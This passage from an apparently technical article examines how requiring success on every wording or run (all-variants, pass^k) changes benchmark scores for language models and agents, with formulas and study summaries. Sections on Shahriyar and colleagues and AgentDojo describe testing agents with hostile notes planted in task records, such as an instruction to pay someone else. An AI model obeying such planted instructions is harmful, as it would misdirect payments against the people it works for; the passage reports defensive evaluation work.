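As with the rewritten repositories, this result doesn't depend on how much the success rate varies between variants. A system with an 80% chance of success on every wording passes all five random wordings with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. So does a system that always succeeds on 80% of the wordings and always fails on the rest.

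The formula assumes that wordings are drawn independently. If they come from a short list without repeats, the second system does worse than the formula predicts. For example, if the system succeeds on eight of the ten wordings in a list, it passes five different wordings with probability 56/252, or 22%.

When a benchmark has a fixed set of variants, only the results of the runs are random. If the success rates on the s variants are p₁ to p_s, the chance of passing all of them is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_s. This product is never higher than the lowest rate, and it is zero if any rate is zero.

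For a fixed set of variants, the score depends on how the success rates are spread as well as on their average. Five variants with a success rate of 0.8 each give a score of 33%. Four at 0.9 and one at 0.4 have the same average but give 26%, and four at 1 and one at 0 give 0%. For a given average, the product of the rates is largest when they are all equal.

The product equals μ^s when averaged over all the sets of variants that the makers could have drawn. A single task's score can depend heavily on which variants they drew, but these differences largely cancel out over hundreds of tasks if the makers draw separately for each one.

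### From one task to a whole benchmark

The expected score on a benchmark with N tasks is the average of μ^s over the tasks:

$$\text{expected all-variants score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i^{\,s}$$

Two systems with the same average score can therefore have very different all-variants scores. The table shows four invented benchmarks, each with an average score of 80%.

| Success rates of the tasks | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 50 |
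|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task at 0.8 | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Half at 1.0, half at 0.6 | 80% | 68% | 54% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% at 1, 20% at 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Spread as Beta(4, 1) | 80% | 67% | 44% | 29% | 17% | 7% |

The first and third rows are the extremes. For a given average, the score is lowest when all tasks are equally hard and highest when the system always passes some tasks and never passes the others. Real benchmarks lie in between.

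Beta(4, 1) is a smooth distribution of success rates with density 4μ³, so high rates are common and low ones are rare. About a third of the tasks have a rate above 0.9. The score is

$$\int_{0}^{1}\mu^{s}\cdot 4\mu^{3}\,d\mu=\frac{4}{4+s}$$

For large s, doubling the number of variants roughly halves the score.

As s grows, μ^s tends to zero for every μ below 1. The score therefore levels off at the share of tasks for which the system is certain to pass every possible variant. That share is 50% in the second row, 80% in the third, and zero in the other two.

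A slowly falling score can look as if it has reached a floor. With Beta(4, 1), the score falls 13 points when a second variant is added, but only two points when a tenth is added. A researcher who stopped at ten would see the curve flatten, although the remaining 29 points would also disappear with enough variants. ReCode's test of s also stopped at ten, so the levelling that Wang and colleagues saw could be either a floor or a slow fall.

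Cao and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, RobustAlpacaEval, has ten paraphrases of each request, which they considered sufficient. The derivation does not support any fixed number in general, because rarer weaknesses take more paraphrases to find. If a model handles 20% of the possible wordings badly, ten random paraphrases have an 11% chance of including none of those wordings. If it handles 2% badly, the chance is 82%.

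Their benchmark gives graded marks, which adds another reason for a curve to flatten. A weak model's score can get close to zero long before the paraphrases cover the ways people word a request. Llama-2-70B-chat, for example, averaged 9.4 out of 100 on its worst wordings, so further paraphrases could lower that figure by at most 9.4 points.

### How far scores fall over repeated runs

Experiments that run real agents repeatedly on tasks with unchanged wording show what such curves look like, and the mathematics is the same. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) write pass^k for one task as ρ^k, where ρ is the agent's true chance of success on that task, and then average over tasks.

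*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* reports how often GPT-5, in a scaffold called Agent S3, succeeded on repeated runs of the same tasks. The tasks come from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary work on a desktop computer. The agent succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. It succeeded in all three runs on 45.4% of tasks, and in all ten runs on about 36%. If every task had been equally hard, with a 57.6% chance of success on each run, the ten-run figure would have been 0.4%.

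A Beta distribution fits this curve well, although its shape is very different from Beta(4, 1). Fitting it to the first two points gives parameters of about 0.28 and 0.21, and the fitted curve predicts 35% for ten runs. Because both parameters are below 1, most tasks have a success rate close to 0 or 1. The fitted curve predicts about 25% for 50 runs, but three points are too few to tell whether the agent is perfectly reliable on some tasks or only nearly so.

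Thinkingbox is a much larger experiment. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or giving an employee access to an application. A run passes only if the agent leaves the company's database in exactly the right state, and 30 of the tasks also have requirements for the final message. The table shows six of the models.

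| Model | Average score | Tasks never solved | Tasks sometimes solved | Tasks solved in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 (25.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 358 | 82 (16.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 (13.4%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 (7.5%) |

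GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but the number of tasks solved in all 20 runs is more than three times as high for Astra. Astra solves most tasks either always or never, like the system in the third row of the invented benchmarks, while Kimi K3 solves nearly every task in some runs but not others.

The ranking also depends on the number of runs. GPT-5.4 scores seven points higher than Astra on single runs but 20 points lower when all 20 runs must succeed. Changing the number of variants, s, can reverse a ranking in the same way, so a benchmark's makers can change which system comes first by their choice of s.

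As in τ-bench, the user's replies vary between runs. The opening message is fixed, but a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer or employee and writes new replies in each run. Li and colleagues therefore describe their results as a test of robustness to a range of user interactions. Some of the fall in the score may come from differences in these replies, but the published figures do not separate this from the agent's own variation.

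Rare faults in the test itself also add up over many runs. Thinkingbox counts technical errors as failures. Li and colleagues audited a sample of 9,157 conversations to check whether the simulated user made things up, and 63 of the conversations (0.7%) ended in a technical error. If every run independently had that error rate, a perfect agent would pass all 20 runs on only 87% of tasks. In the same audit, two language models flagged 6.3% of the simulated user's replies as containing made-up information, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked.

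Faulty variants also lower the score more as the number of variants per task grows. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's variants have lost their original meaning, so even a perfect system fails them. That system's all-variants score would be at most about 90% with five variants per task, 67% with 20, and 36% with 50. Each variant therefore needs more careful checking when a benchmark has many per task.

### Comparing benchmarks with different numbers of variants

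If a task has M variants and the system passes c of them, the following fraction estimates its score for any smaller number s:

$$\hat{\mu}^{(s)}=\binom{c}{s}\Big/\binom{M}{s}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose s of the M variants, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only passes. Yao and colleagues introduced the same formula for pass^k, with runs in place of variants. If the variants are independent random draws, the fraction is an unbiased estimate of μ^s, meaning it is right on average. For a fixed set, it is the chance that s variants picked at random from that set all pass.

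In the opening example, which has 100 tasks with five variants each, Agent 1 passes all five variants of 60 tasks and four of the five on another 25. For s = 2, six of the ten possible pairs of variants on each of those 25 tasks contain only passes, so these tasks add 15 points to the 60 from the fully passed tasks.

| | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 4 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 80% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 60% |
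| Agent 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The all-variants score of 60% is only the last point on each curve. The full curves show that Agent 1 is at least as good for every s.

In the same way, anyone with the number of passes per question could recalculate *DynaMath*'s ten-variant scores for s = 3 and compare them with those of *UGMathBench*. The subjects and the kinds of variant would still differ, but one benchmark would no longer look harder merely because it has more variants. The formula only converts scores to fewer variants. Estimating a ten-variant score from three variants per task requires an assumption about how success rates are distributed, such as the Beta curve above.

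When c is smaller than s, the fraction is zero, because every choice of s variants includes at least one failure. Li and colleagues consider this a drawback for difficult tasks, on which few models would score above zero. They instead report (c/M)^s, with M = 20 runs, which is above zero if the agent succeeds at least once. The table compares the two estimates.

| Passes out of 20 | Subset formula, s = 20 | (c/20)²⁰ | Subset formula, s = 5 | (c/20)⁵ |
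|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 19 | 0% | 36% | 75% | 77% |
| 18 | 0% | 12% | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.0001% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% (rounded) | 0% | 0.03% |

At s = 20, the alternative adds almost no credit for difficult tasks. An agent that solves a task in half of its runs gets about one millionth of the credit for that task. Almost all of the extra credit comes from tasks that the agent nearly always solves.

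The alternative is also too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu, two of the Thinkingbox paper's authors, attribute this to reusing the same runs as if they were new. For an agent with a true success rate of 0.9, the chance of 20 passes in a row is 12%, but (c/20)²⁰ averages 26%.

The bias is visible in the published results. Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.6% for GPT-5.4, although it solved only 25.2% of the tasks in all 20 runs. They report 0.7% for Grok 4.3, which solved no task in all 20 runs. The figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is exactly its share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, so it was probably calculated with the unbiased formula. If so, the published figures understate its lead over GPT-5.4, giving 17 points instead of the 22 that the unbiased formula gives.

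Lowering s is a better way to avoid zero scores. With 20 runs and s = 5, a task needs only five passes to score above zero, and the estimate is still unbiased.

### Sampling error

When s equals M, each task contributes either 0 or 1. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger population, a score S over N tasks has a standard error of √(S(1 − S)/N). For Claude Opus 5 on Thinkingbox, this is 2.2 points, which agrees with the published 95% interval of 43.2% to 51.8%.

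Testing more variants than s makes the estimate more precise. Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact variance of the subset formula for repeated runs. It also holds for independently drawn variants with one run each:

$$\operatorname{Var}=\sum_{r=1}^{s}\frac{\binom{s}{r}\binom{M-s}{s-r}}{\binom{M}{s}}\left(\mu^{2s-r}-\mu^{2s}\right)$$

The fraction is the probability that two random choices of s variants have exactly r variants in common. The more two choices overlap, the less new information the second one adds. For 100 tasks with μ = 0.8 and s = 5, the standard error from variants and runs falls from 4.7 points with five variants per task to 1.9 points with 20.

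More variants do not make up for a small number of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure for the wider population of tasks was 7.3 points. Further runs would have made the estimates for those 20 tasks more precise without adding information about other tasks. Likewise, the error bars for a benchmark of 100 tasks with five variants each should be based on a sample of 100 tasks, not 500 independent results.

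Detecting small differences between systems takes many runs, even when researchers compare only average scores. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs of each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. These figures assume the median variation between runs that they observed.

### Separating the effect of variants from chance

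Comparing the score over s variants with pass^s from s runs of the original controls for run-to-run variation. If the changes made no difference, the two scores would differ only by sampling error.

This control can show an effect that doesn't appear in the average score. Suppose that, for every task, a system always succeeds on half of the possible wordings and has a 60% chance of succeeding on each of the others. If the original wording is equally likely to come from either half, the average score is 80% on both the originals and the variants.

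On half of the tasks, the original is an easy wording and passes all five runs. On the other half, it is a hard wording that passes each run with probability 0.6, so it passes all five with probability 0.6⁵, or 8%. Averaged over all tasks, pass^5 is 54%. With five random wordings, the all-variants score is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The 21-point gap comes entirely from differences between wordings, since five different wordings are much more likely to include a hard one than a single wording repeated five times.

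In real benchmarks, the original task is often not typical of its variants. It may be better written, or the system may have seen it in training, and either would widen the gap. Comparing the average score on the originals with the average score on the variants shows whether the variants are harder overall.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* includes a small version of this control. The researchers ran each agent three times in an unchanged desktop environment, then combined the first run with one run in each of two environments that differed only cosmetically.

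| Agent | Single runs, unchanged | Single runs, mixed | All three runs, unchanged | All three runs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 67.5% | 61.2% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 56.1% | 45.4% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 51.6% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

Most of the unreliability appeared even when the environment stayed the same. Claude's score fell nine points between single runs and three runs in the same environment, and another 5.5 points with the cosmetic changes. Only Claude's loss was statistically significant. The comparison probably understates the effect of the changes, because the two conditions share one of their three runs.

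The significance test was McNemar's, which suits this kind of comparison because it is based on changes in individual tasks. If b tasks go from unreliable to solved in all three runs and c tasks go the other way, the statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For GPT-5 in Agent S3, losses exceeded gains by ten tasks. This difference was not significant, so at least 27 tasks in total must have changed status.

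The control is still needed when an agent runs at temperature 0, because its results can still vary between runs. In the same study, the researchers used temperature 0 and removed the small numerical differences that arise when a server processes several requests together. The open model OpenCUA still succeeded in 25.9% of single runs but in all three runs on only 18.0% of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores for whole benchmark runs varied no less at temperature 0 than at the usual settings.

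Estimating σ², the variance of the success rate between variants, requires running each variant more than once, and the control cannot provide this estimate. Two runs on the same randomly drawn variant both pass with probability μ² + σ², while two runs on different variants both pass with probability μ², so the difference between the two rates estimates σ². In the example above, the rates are 68% and 64%, so σ² is 0.04.

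Repeated runs also make the score for a fixed set of variants more precise. Suppose a system passes 10, 10, 9, 9 and 5 out of ten runs on the five variants of a task. The product of the pass rates is 1 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%, which estimates the chance of passing all five variants with one run each. Unlike (c/M)^s, this product is unbiased, because every factor comes from separate runs. With only one run per variant, the task would have been scored as a pass or a fail, which would not have shown that the fifth variant accounts for most of the failures.

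## How the score changes with the kind of variants

Two benchmarks that each have ten variants per task can differ greatly in strictness. One may only reword each request, while the other also changes names, examples or the surrounding code.

Like any other added variant, one of a new kind can only lower the all-variants score or leave it unchanged. How far the score falls depends on whether the new kind breaks tasks that had passed so far. If a system passes every variant of kind A on a share a of the tasks, and every variant of kind B on a share b, then

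$$\max(0,\;a+b-1)\;\le\;\text{score over both kinds}\;\le\;\min(a,b)$$

The score reaches the upper limit when every task that fails on the easier kind of variant also fails on the harder kind. This limit doesn't apply to averages, which rise when an easy kind is added.

Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks in their original form. Ten near-identical rewordings, which change only a word or two, each make the model fail two of those 80 tasks. The failed tasks are mostly the same ones each time, so all ten rewordings together affect only six. A single rewrite that renames the function and its variables makes the model fail 20 of the 80. No variant makes the model solve a task it originally failed.

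| Versions tested | Average score | All-variants score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Original and ten rewordings | 78.2% | 74% |
| Original and one rewrite | 70% | 60% |
| All twelve | 76.7% | 54% to 60% |

Adding the rewrite to the original and the ten rewordings lowers the average by 1.5 points, because the rewrite is only one of twelve versions. Adding it lowers the all-variants score by at least 14 points.

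Adding real paraphrases also has a diminishing effect. For each request, Cao and colleagues calculated the worst mark in every possible selection of wordings. For Llama-2-70B-chat, going from one wording to two lowered the average worst mark by 8.2 points, but going from ten to eleven lowered it by only about half a point.

If one kind of variant is much harder than the rest, it can determine the all-variants score almost alone. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) gave small language models errands such as paying an invoice. Qwen3-8B, when warned not to trust notes in the records, completed all 64 tasks in their original form and with each of 13 harmless edits, so its all-variants score over those 14 versions was 100%. Ten more versions of each task contained a hostile note, such as an instruction to pay somebody else. If a pass also requires not following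 the note, Qwen3-8B passed all 24 versions of only five tasks, or 8%.

### Ten kinds of change to HumanEval

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment*, changed HumanEval's prompts in ten ways. They are a different team from ReCode's, despite the shared surnames. They produced 12,834 variants, about 78 per problem, and had five models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters write ten programs for each. The table shows the change in pass@1, in percentage points, for the two strongest models.

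| Change | Variants | DeepSeek (68.0% on originals) | Llama 3.1 (57.6% on originals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos in function name | 1,629 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Synonyms in function name | 1,093 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| Typos in variable names | 1,640 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Synonyms in variable names | 740 | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| Typos in description | 1,640 | −2.6 | −0.1 |
| Synonyms in description | 1,636 | −2.8 | 0.0 |
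| Paraphrased description | 1,640 | −7.9 | −3.4 |
| Description rewritten from examples | 1,640 | −7.8 | −3.1 |
| Examples added | 1,012 | −5.5 | −7.2 |
| Examples removed | 164 | −11.7 | −2.6 |

The hardest kind of variant depends on the model. DeepSeek's success rate fell most when the prompt had no examples, and Llama's fell most when the prompt had extra examples. Every problem has exactly one version without examples, and DeepSeek solved 56.3% of those. Its expected all-variants score over all ten kinds therefore cannot exceed 56.3%, however well it does on the other kinds.

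The gains from replacing variable names with synonyms may arise only because the problems this change covers are easier. Many variable names have few synonyms or none, so the change produced fewer than half as many variants as most others.

Longtian Wang and colleagues also report "mutation bias", the average size of the change in a prompt's success rate, whether up or down. For DeepSeek's paraphrases it was 16.7 points, while the net loss was 7.9, so losses averaged 12.3 points per prompt and gains 4.4. However, the models sampled their programs at temperature 0.8, so some of this is run-to-run variation. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, the success rates of two batches of ten attempts at the identical prompt differ by about 18 points on average. A mutation bias above zero therefore does not prove that changing the prompts had an effect, although the researchers treat it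 as proof.

Two of the figures reported for CodeLlama on the rewritten descriptions cannot both be right. Its success rate is said to rise by 19.7 points, but its mutation bias, the average size of the changes in either direction, is given as 11.2, and the average change cannot be larger than that. The results also include each model's score on the best variant of every problem but not on the worst, which would be the all-variants score.

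An average over several kinds of variants can even be higher than the original score. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash solved about 83% of 100 programming problems in their original form and averaged 87.3% over five kinds of rewriting. Retelling a problem as a story raised the score by 7.4 points, while moving it to another subject area lowered it by 10.5 points, to 72.5%. The model's all-variants score over all five kinds can therefore be no higher than 72.5%.

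### Vaguer wording on two benchmarks

Averages can also hide how often a change does harm. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) compares HumanEval with LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 competition problems. LiveCodeBench problems have longer descriptions than HumanEval's docstrings, plus explicit input limits, format rules and worked examples, which partly repeat one another. GPT-5-mini rewrote the prompts, and ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to Claude Sonnet 4, answered them with greedy decoding.

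Replacing precise words and names with vaguer ones, such as "sort" with "arrange", lowered the average score by 7.1 points on HumanEval but only 0.2 points on LiveCodeBench. Akli and colleagues conclude that a prompt with several overlapping parts protects a model against poor wording.

Another possible explanation, based on their counts of individual problems, is that LiveCodeBench had far more unsolved problems that could turn into gains, about 800 per model compared with about 44 on HumanEval. Vaguer wording made models fail a similar share of the problems they had solved before on both benchmarks. The average model lost 43 of about 258 on LiveCodeBench (17%) and 19.5 of about 120 on HumanEval (16%). On LiveCodeBench, however, it also gained 41 problems that it had failed before.

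An all-variants score drops problems that a model solves in the original but fails in a variant, and gives no credit for problems it solves only in a variant. The table shows this score for Claude Sonnet 4, using the original and the vaguer version of each problem.

| | Original | Vaguer version | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 95.7% | 89.0% | 88.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 51.1% | 49.9% | 45.0% |

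The average success rate falls by 6.7 points on one benchmark and 1.2 on the other, but requiring success on both versions lowers the score by similar amounts, 7.3 and 6.1 points respectively.

Some of the gains may come from replacing words that suggested the wrong method. In a problem about exchanging currencies, a model worked backwards through the list of countries and got 3 instead of 5. When the prompt said "resource" instead of "currency", it worked forwards and passed. Akli and colleagues think the financial term triggered a memorized approach, but they describe their study as exploratory, and any small change can affect whether a borderline answer passes. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) develops rules for improving prompts from the same observation, that changes which break a correct answer can also repair a wrong one.

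Models differed in whether changing the function's name or its description lowered their scores more. When the description changed but the function kept its name, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 3.1 points on HumanEval, and changing the name as well lowered its score by another 9.1. StarCoder2-15B lost 11.0 points from the description change and only 0.6 from the name change.

Formatting noise and typos lowered scores by about one point on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench. Deleting a requirement lowered them by 11.8 points on HumanEval and 0.9 on LiveCodeBench, but such prompts should not be included in an all-variants score because they describe a different task. For example, one problem is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. Without the words "distinct positive", negative numbers are allowed and there is no smallest sum, but the answer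 in the tests is still 18 for n = 5 and k = 4.

### Random, fixed and searched variants

A benchmark can rarely test every allowed variant. The score on the variants it does test is an upper limit on the score over all of them, because the system might fail on an untested one. The gap between the two scores depends on how the benchmark's makers choose which variants to test.

Suppose a task has 50 allowed wordings and a system always fails two of them, so the task counts as failed when all 50 are tested. A random sample of five wordings misses both failing ones 81% of the time, and the task then counts as solved. A fixed catalogue of five wordings gives the same result every time, but that result is correct only if the catalogue includes at least one of the two. A search for failing wordings is the most likely of the three methods to find one.

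Random sampling lets evaluators estimate how a system would do on further variants from the same source. A fixed catalogue gives every system the same test, so scores are comparable, but developers can train on it. A search gives the tightest upper limit, but it may find different variants for each system, so a lower score may only mean that the search worked better on that system.

Sarker, Downing and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between random and guided choice in *Assessing, Exploiting, and Mitigating Syntactic Robustness Failures in LLM-Based Code Generation*. Each prompt asks for a C program based on a mathematical formula, and its variants change only the formula. For example, one prompt contains x = a^b, and its variant contains the equivalent x + b = a^b + b. GPT-4o handled the first correctly, but for the second it wrote a program that set x to a^b + b. They applied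 up to five such changes to the formulas in 52 prompts, which gave about 4,000 variants.

They then tested GPT-3.5 with four ways of choosing the steps, using prompts that require mathematical reasoning. The percentages are averages over one to five steps.

| Choice of rewriting steps | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| Random, including steps that cancel each other out | 36.1% |
| Random, excluding steps that cancel each other out | 30.2% |
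| Weighted by the damage each rule had done | 17.5% |
| Random, from the most damaging half of the rules | 14.6% |

Guided choice roughly halved the success rate, although all four methods drew on the same rules. It ranked the rules by their overall effect and did not look for the worst variant of each prompt, so a closer search could find even lower scores. These figures are averages, and an all-variants score on the same programs could only be equal or lower.

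The type of task made as much difference as the search. Over eight combinations of model and prompting method, the average score was 83.8% when the program only had to evaluate the formula, but 42.9% when the model first had to solve or integrate it. OpenAI's o4-mini, a newer model, lost only about two points after five of the most damaging steps. But Sarker and colleagues had ranked the rules by their effect on GPT-3.5, so they had not searched for the steps that would hurt o4-mini most.

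Simplifying the formulas before the models saw them raised the average from 54.1% to 74.4%. The gain is partly a result of the design, because the simplification rules undo many of the rewriting rules, for instance by deleting a number that a rewrite had added to both sides.

Searching is harder for ordinary language. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) points out that it is hard to find the paraphrase that gives the worst result while keeping the meaning. A search counts any candidate that makes the system fail as a success, even if the candidate accidentally changed the task. If 2% of candidates change the task and the search tries 50 per task, it will include at least one of them on about 64% of tasks.

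### Broken variants

The ceilings calculated earlier for a perfect solver assume that each variant independently has a 2% chance of being broken. The solver's average score would be about 98% however the broken variants are spread across tasks, but its all-variants score depends heavily on how they are spread. The table shows the highest possible all-variants score when 2% of all variants are broken.

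| Position of the broken variants | 5 variants per task | 50 variants per task |
|---|---|---|
| All variants of the same 2% of tasks | 98% | 98% |
| Independent | 90% | 36% |
| Spread over as many tasks as possible | 90% | 0% |

The bottom row could occur if a benchmark applies each of 50 kinds of change once per task and one kind always changes the meaning. Every task then has one broken variant, so no system can score above zero, even though 98% of the variants are fine.

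Faults tend to affect whole kinds of variants. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) implemented 39 code transformations that four earlier publications had presented as preserving a program's behavior. They inspected up to 20 changed functions for each transformation and found that 23 of the 39 could change what the code did. A faulty transformation may still work on most functions, so the share of broken variants could be far below 23 in 39.

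A variant can also be easier than intended. In an example from Longtian Wang and colleagues, adding "Avoid the empty string" to a description raised the number of correct programs from three in ten to six in ten. The addition states a detail that the original description had conveyed only through its example, though the researchers present it as a small change that keeps the same meaning. Such a variant raises the average score but not the all-variants score, because the system still has to pass the other variants.

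Checking variants before testing any system on them is safer than discarding every variant that all systems fail. Discarding those variants would remove many of the broken ones, but also the hardest valid ones.

### Executable task contracts

Shahriyar and colleagues propose doing this with a program that they call an executable task contract. The contract for an invoice lists the facts that must stay the same, such as the amount and currency, and the relations between them, such as which payee the invoice names. It also defines the outcome that counts as finishing the task, the fields that an edit may change, and the routes an agent may take to the outcome. An altered task, or candidate, is valid only if it passes four checks:

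$$\text{Valid}=K\wedge L\wedge \text{SameTask}\wedge F$$

K requires a well-formed candidate, and L requires every edit to be permitted. SameTask requires the protected facts, relations and outcome to be unchanged. F requires at least one accepted route to lead to the original outcome. The examples below assume a contract that permits changes to notes and payment routes.

| Candidate | Result |
|---|---|
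| Hostile note in the note field | Valid |
| Main payment route disabled, backup route working | Valid |
| Required field deleted | Rejected by K |
| Instruction in a field that must not change | Rejected by L |
| Payee changed from A to B | Rejected by SameTask |
| Every accepted route disabled | Rejected by F |

A common alternative is to replay a saved solution and accept the candidate if it still works. This check gave the wrong answer on 48 of 96 candidates tested in simulations small enough to search exhaustively. It rejected 32 valid candidates because the saved steps failed, although a backup route worked. It wrongly accepted the other 16 because the saved steps still worked, although these candidates had changed the task by accepting an extra recipient.

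Another method is to accept any candidate whose text is close enough to the original. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the distance between the lists measures how similar the texts are. With four such models, this method accepted 75% to 100% of the edits that changed the task and rejected 24% to 45% of the valid hostile notes. Adding a note can change the text much more than replacing one payee's name with another, even though only the new payee changes the task.

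These errors changed the conclusions about the agents. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters produced 14,336 runs, and the researchers scored the same runs under each rule. With one similarity threshold, Mistral-7B appeared to fall for an attack on all 64 tasks. On 38 of them, the attack appeared to succeed only on versions in which a key fact had changed, leaving 26 tasks with valid successes. The threshold had also excluded many valid notes, and including all of them raised the count to 48.

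Even a valid variant does not test an agent that never encounters the change. In AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks of this type, the hostile text reached the agent in only 1,089 of 2,592 runs. An all-variants score would also credit the agent for completing the task in the other runs, where it had no attack to resist.

A contract's quality depends on whether it specifies the right requirements. Of 192 candidates, a contract that accepted only the main route allowed 64, and one that also accepted the backup allowed 80. A deliberately faulty contract that ignored the recipient allowed 128. Shahriyar and colleagues built these cases to show that the simpler checks can fail, so the counts do not measure how often they fail in existing benchmarks.

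### Ratings, tests and contracts compared

Contracts work best for structured records and cannot establish that two freely worded requests mean the same thing. People can judge that, but usually only for a sample. ReCode's raters saw about five pairs per transformation. Akli and colleagues had a language model judge every variant, then checked about eleven for each combination of benchmark and kind of change. If eleven random variants contain no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take 149 variants without an error.

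Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs. Any difference proves that the programs are not equivalent, but programs that agree on every tested input may still differ on others. Sarker and colleagues graded the models' programs this way, comparing each with a reference solution on 100 random inputs. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs would pass this test 37% of the time, although they found no wrong acceptances when they reviewed 100 programs by hand. Differential testing can also check rewritten code before an agent works on it, much as the repository study did with its projects' own tests. It cannot check reworded requests, because they are not executable.

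For the formulas themselves, Sarker and colleagues rely on algebra, which they describe as unambiguous and needing no human raters. But multiplying both sides of an equation by the same number preserves its solutions only if the number is not zero. Their rules exclude zero as a written number but allow multiplication by a letter such as a, so the prompt or the test inputs have to rule out a = 0.

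### Typos and unnatural code

A variant can keep the original prompt's meaning but use wording that hardly anyone would write. An average can give such variants a small weight, but under all-variants scoring, failure on any variant fails the task, even if only one user in ten thousand would type it. Whether to include unusual variants therefore matters much more for an all-variants score than for an average.

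*Code Roulette* (2025) groups keyboard typos with synonyms and paraphrases as differences to expect between users, and Longtian Wang and colleagues include typos for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues, however, class them as unnatural. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a typo. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) replaces one character with a random letter and compares the result to a typing error, but real slips tend to hit neighboring keys, and changing a single letter can change the meaning of a prompt, for example by turning "now" into "not".

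*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing* (Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) asked developers which changes to code seem natural. Four senior developers helped define what makes a change natural, and ten developers then rated more than a thousand transformed programs. They considered 58.8% of the changes natural and 19.3% unnatural. Renaming the variable `val1` to `b5saeqw1`, for example, was unnatural. When the researchers tested automatic repair tools on the programs, only 52.4% of the cases that exposed a weakness came from natural changes. The tools' relative robustness also varied considerably depending on whether the test included changes that weren't considered natural.

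Le-Cong and colleagues argue that tests should use natural changes first, since developers may otherwise spend their effort on weaknesses that rarely matter. Natural changes still accounted for 52.4% of the failures in their study, and for 58.8% of the transformations. If both percentages refer to the same set, a natural change exposed a weakness about three quarters as often as an unnatural one.

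Including unnatural variants is more justified when someone may be trying to make the system fail, because attackers have no reason to write naturally. A benchmark that publishes the result for every variant can be useful in both situations, since anyone can compute the all-variants score with or without the typos and odd names.

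## How the score relates to consistency across variants

Consistency across variants can mean outcome consistency, the share of tasks on which the variants all pass or all fail, or answer consistency, the share on which the system gives the same answer to every variant, right or wrong. A system that fails every variant of every task has perfect outcome consistency but an all-variants score of zero.

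Suppose four questions each come in three wordings, and the correct answer is always 12.

| Question | Answers to the three wordings | Same outcome | Same answer | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 12, 12, 15 | no | no | no |
| 3 | 15, 15, 15 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | 15, 9, 20 | yes | no | no |

Outcome consistency is 75%, answer consistency is 50%, and the all-variants score is 25%. If all variants of a question share one correct answer, the all-variants score can equal but never exceed answer consistency, which can equal but never exceed outcome consistency. This is because a system that gets every variant of a question right gives the same answer each time, and a system that gives the same answer each time is either right on all the variants or wrong on all of them.

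This order may not hold when the correct answer changes between variants. In *DynaMath*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to give 2π as the period of any sine wave, so its answers were consistent but its outcomes were not. Answer consistency is also hard to define for code, because two programs can differ in every line and still pass the same tests.

*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, measures how consistent a system's answers are over repeated runs and calls this verdict agreement. It reports verdict agreement alongside pass@k and pass^k because neither of those distinguishes a system whose answers vary from one that is consistently wrong. The two scores together do distinguish them, because a case counts toward pass@k but not pass^k exactly when some of the k attempts are right and others wrong. Subtracting pass^k from pass@k therefore gives the share of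 mixed cases. Verdict agreement also shows whether the wrong verdicts were all the same.

### Average score, consistency and all-variants score

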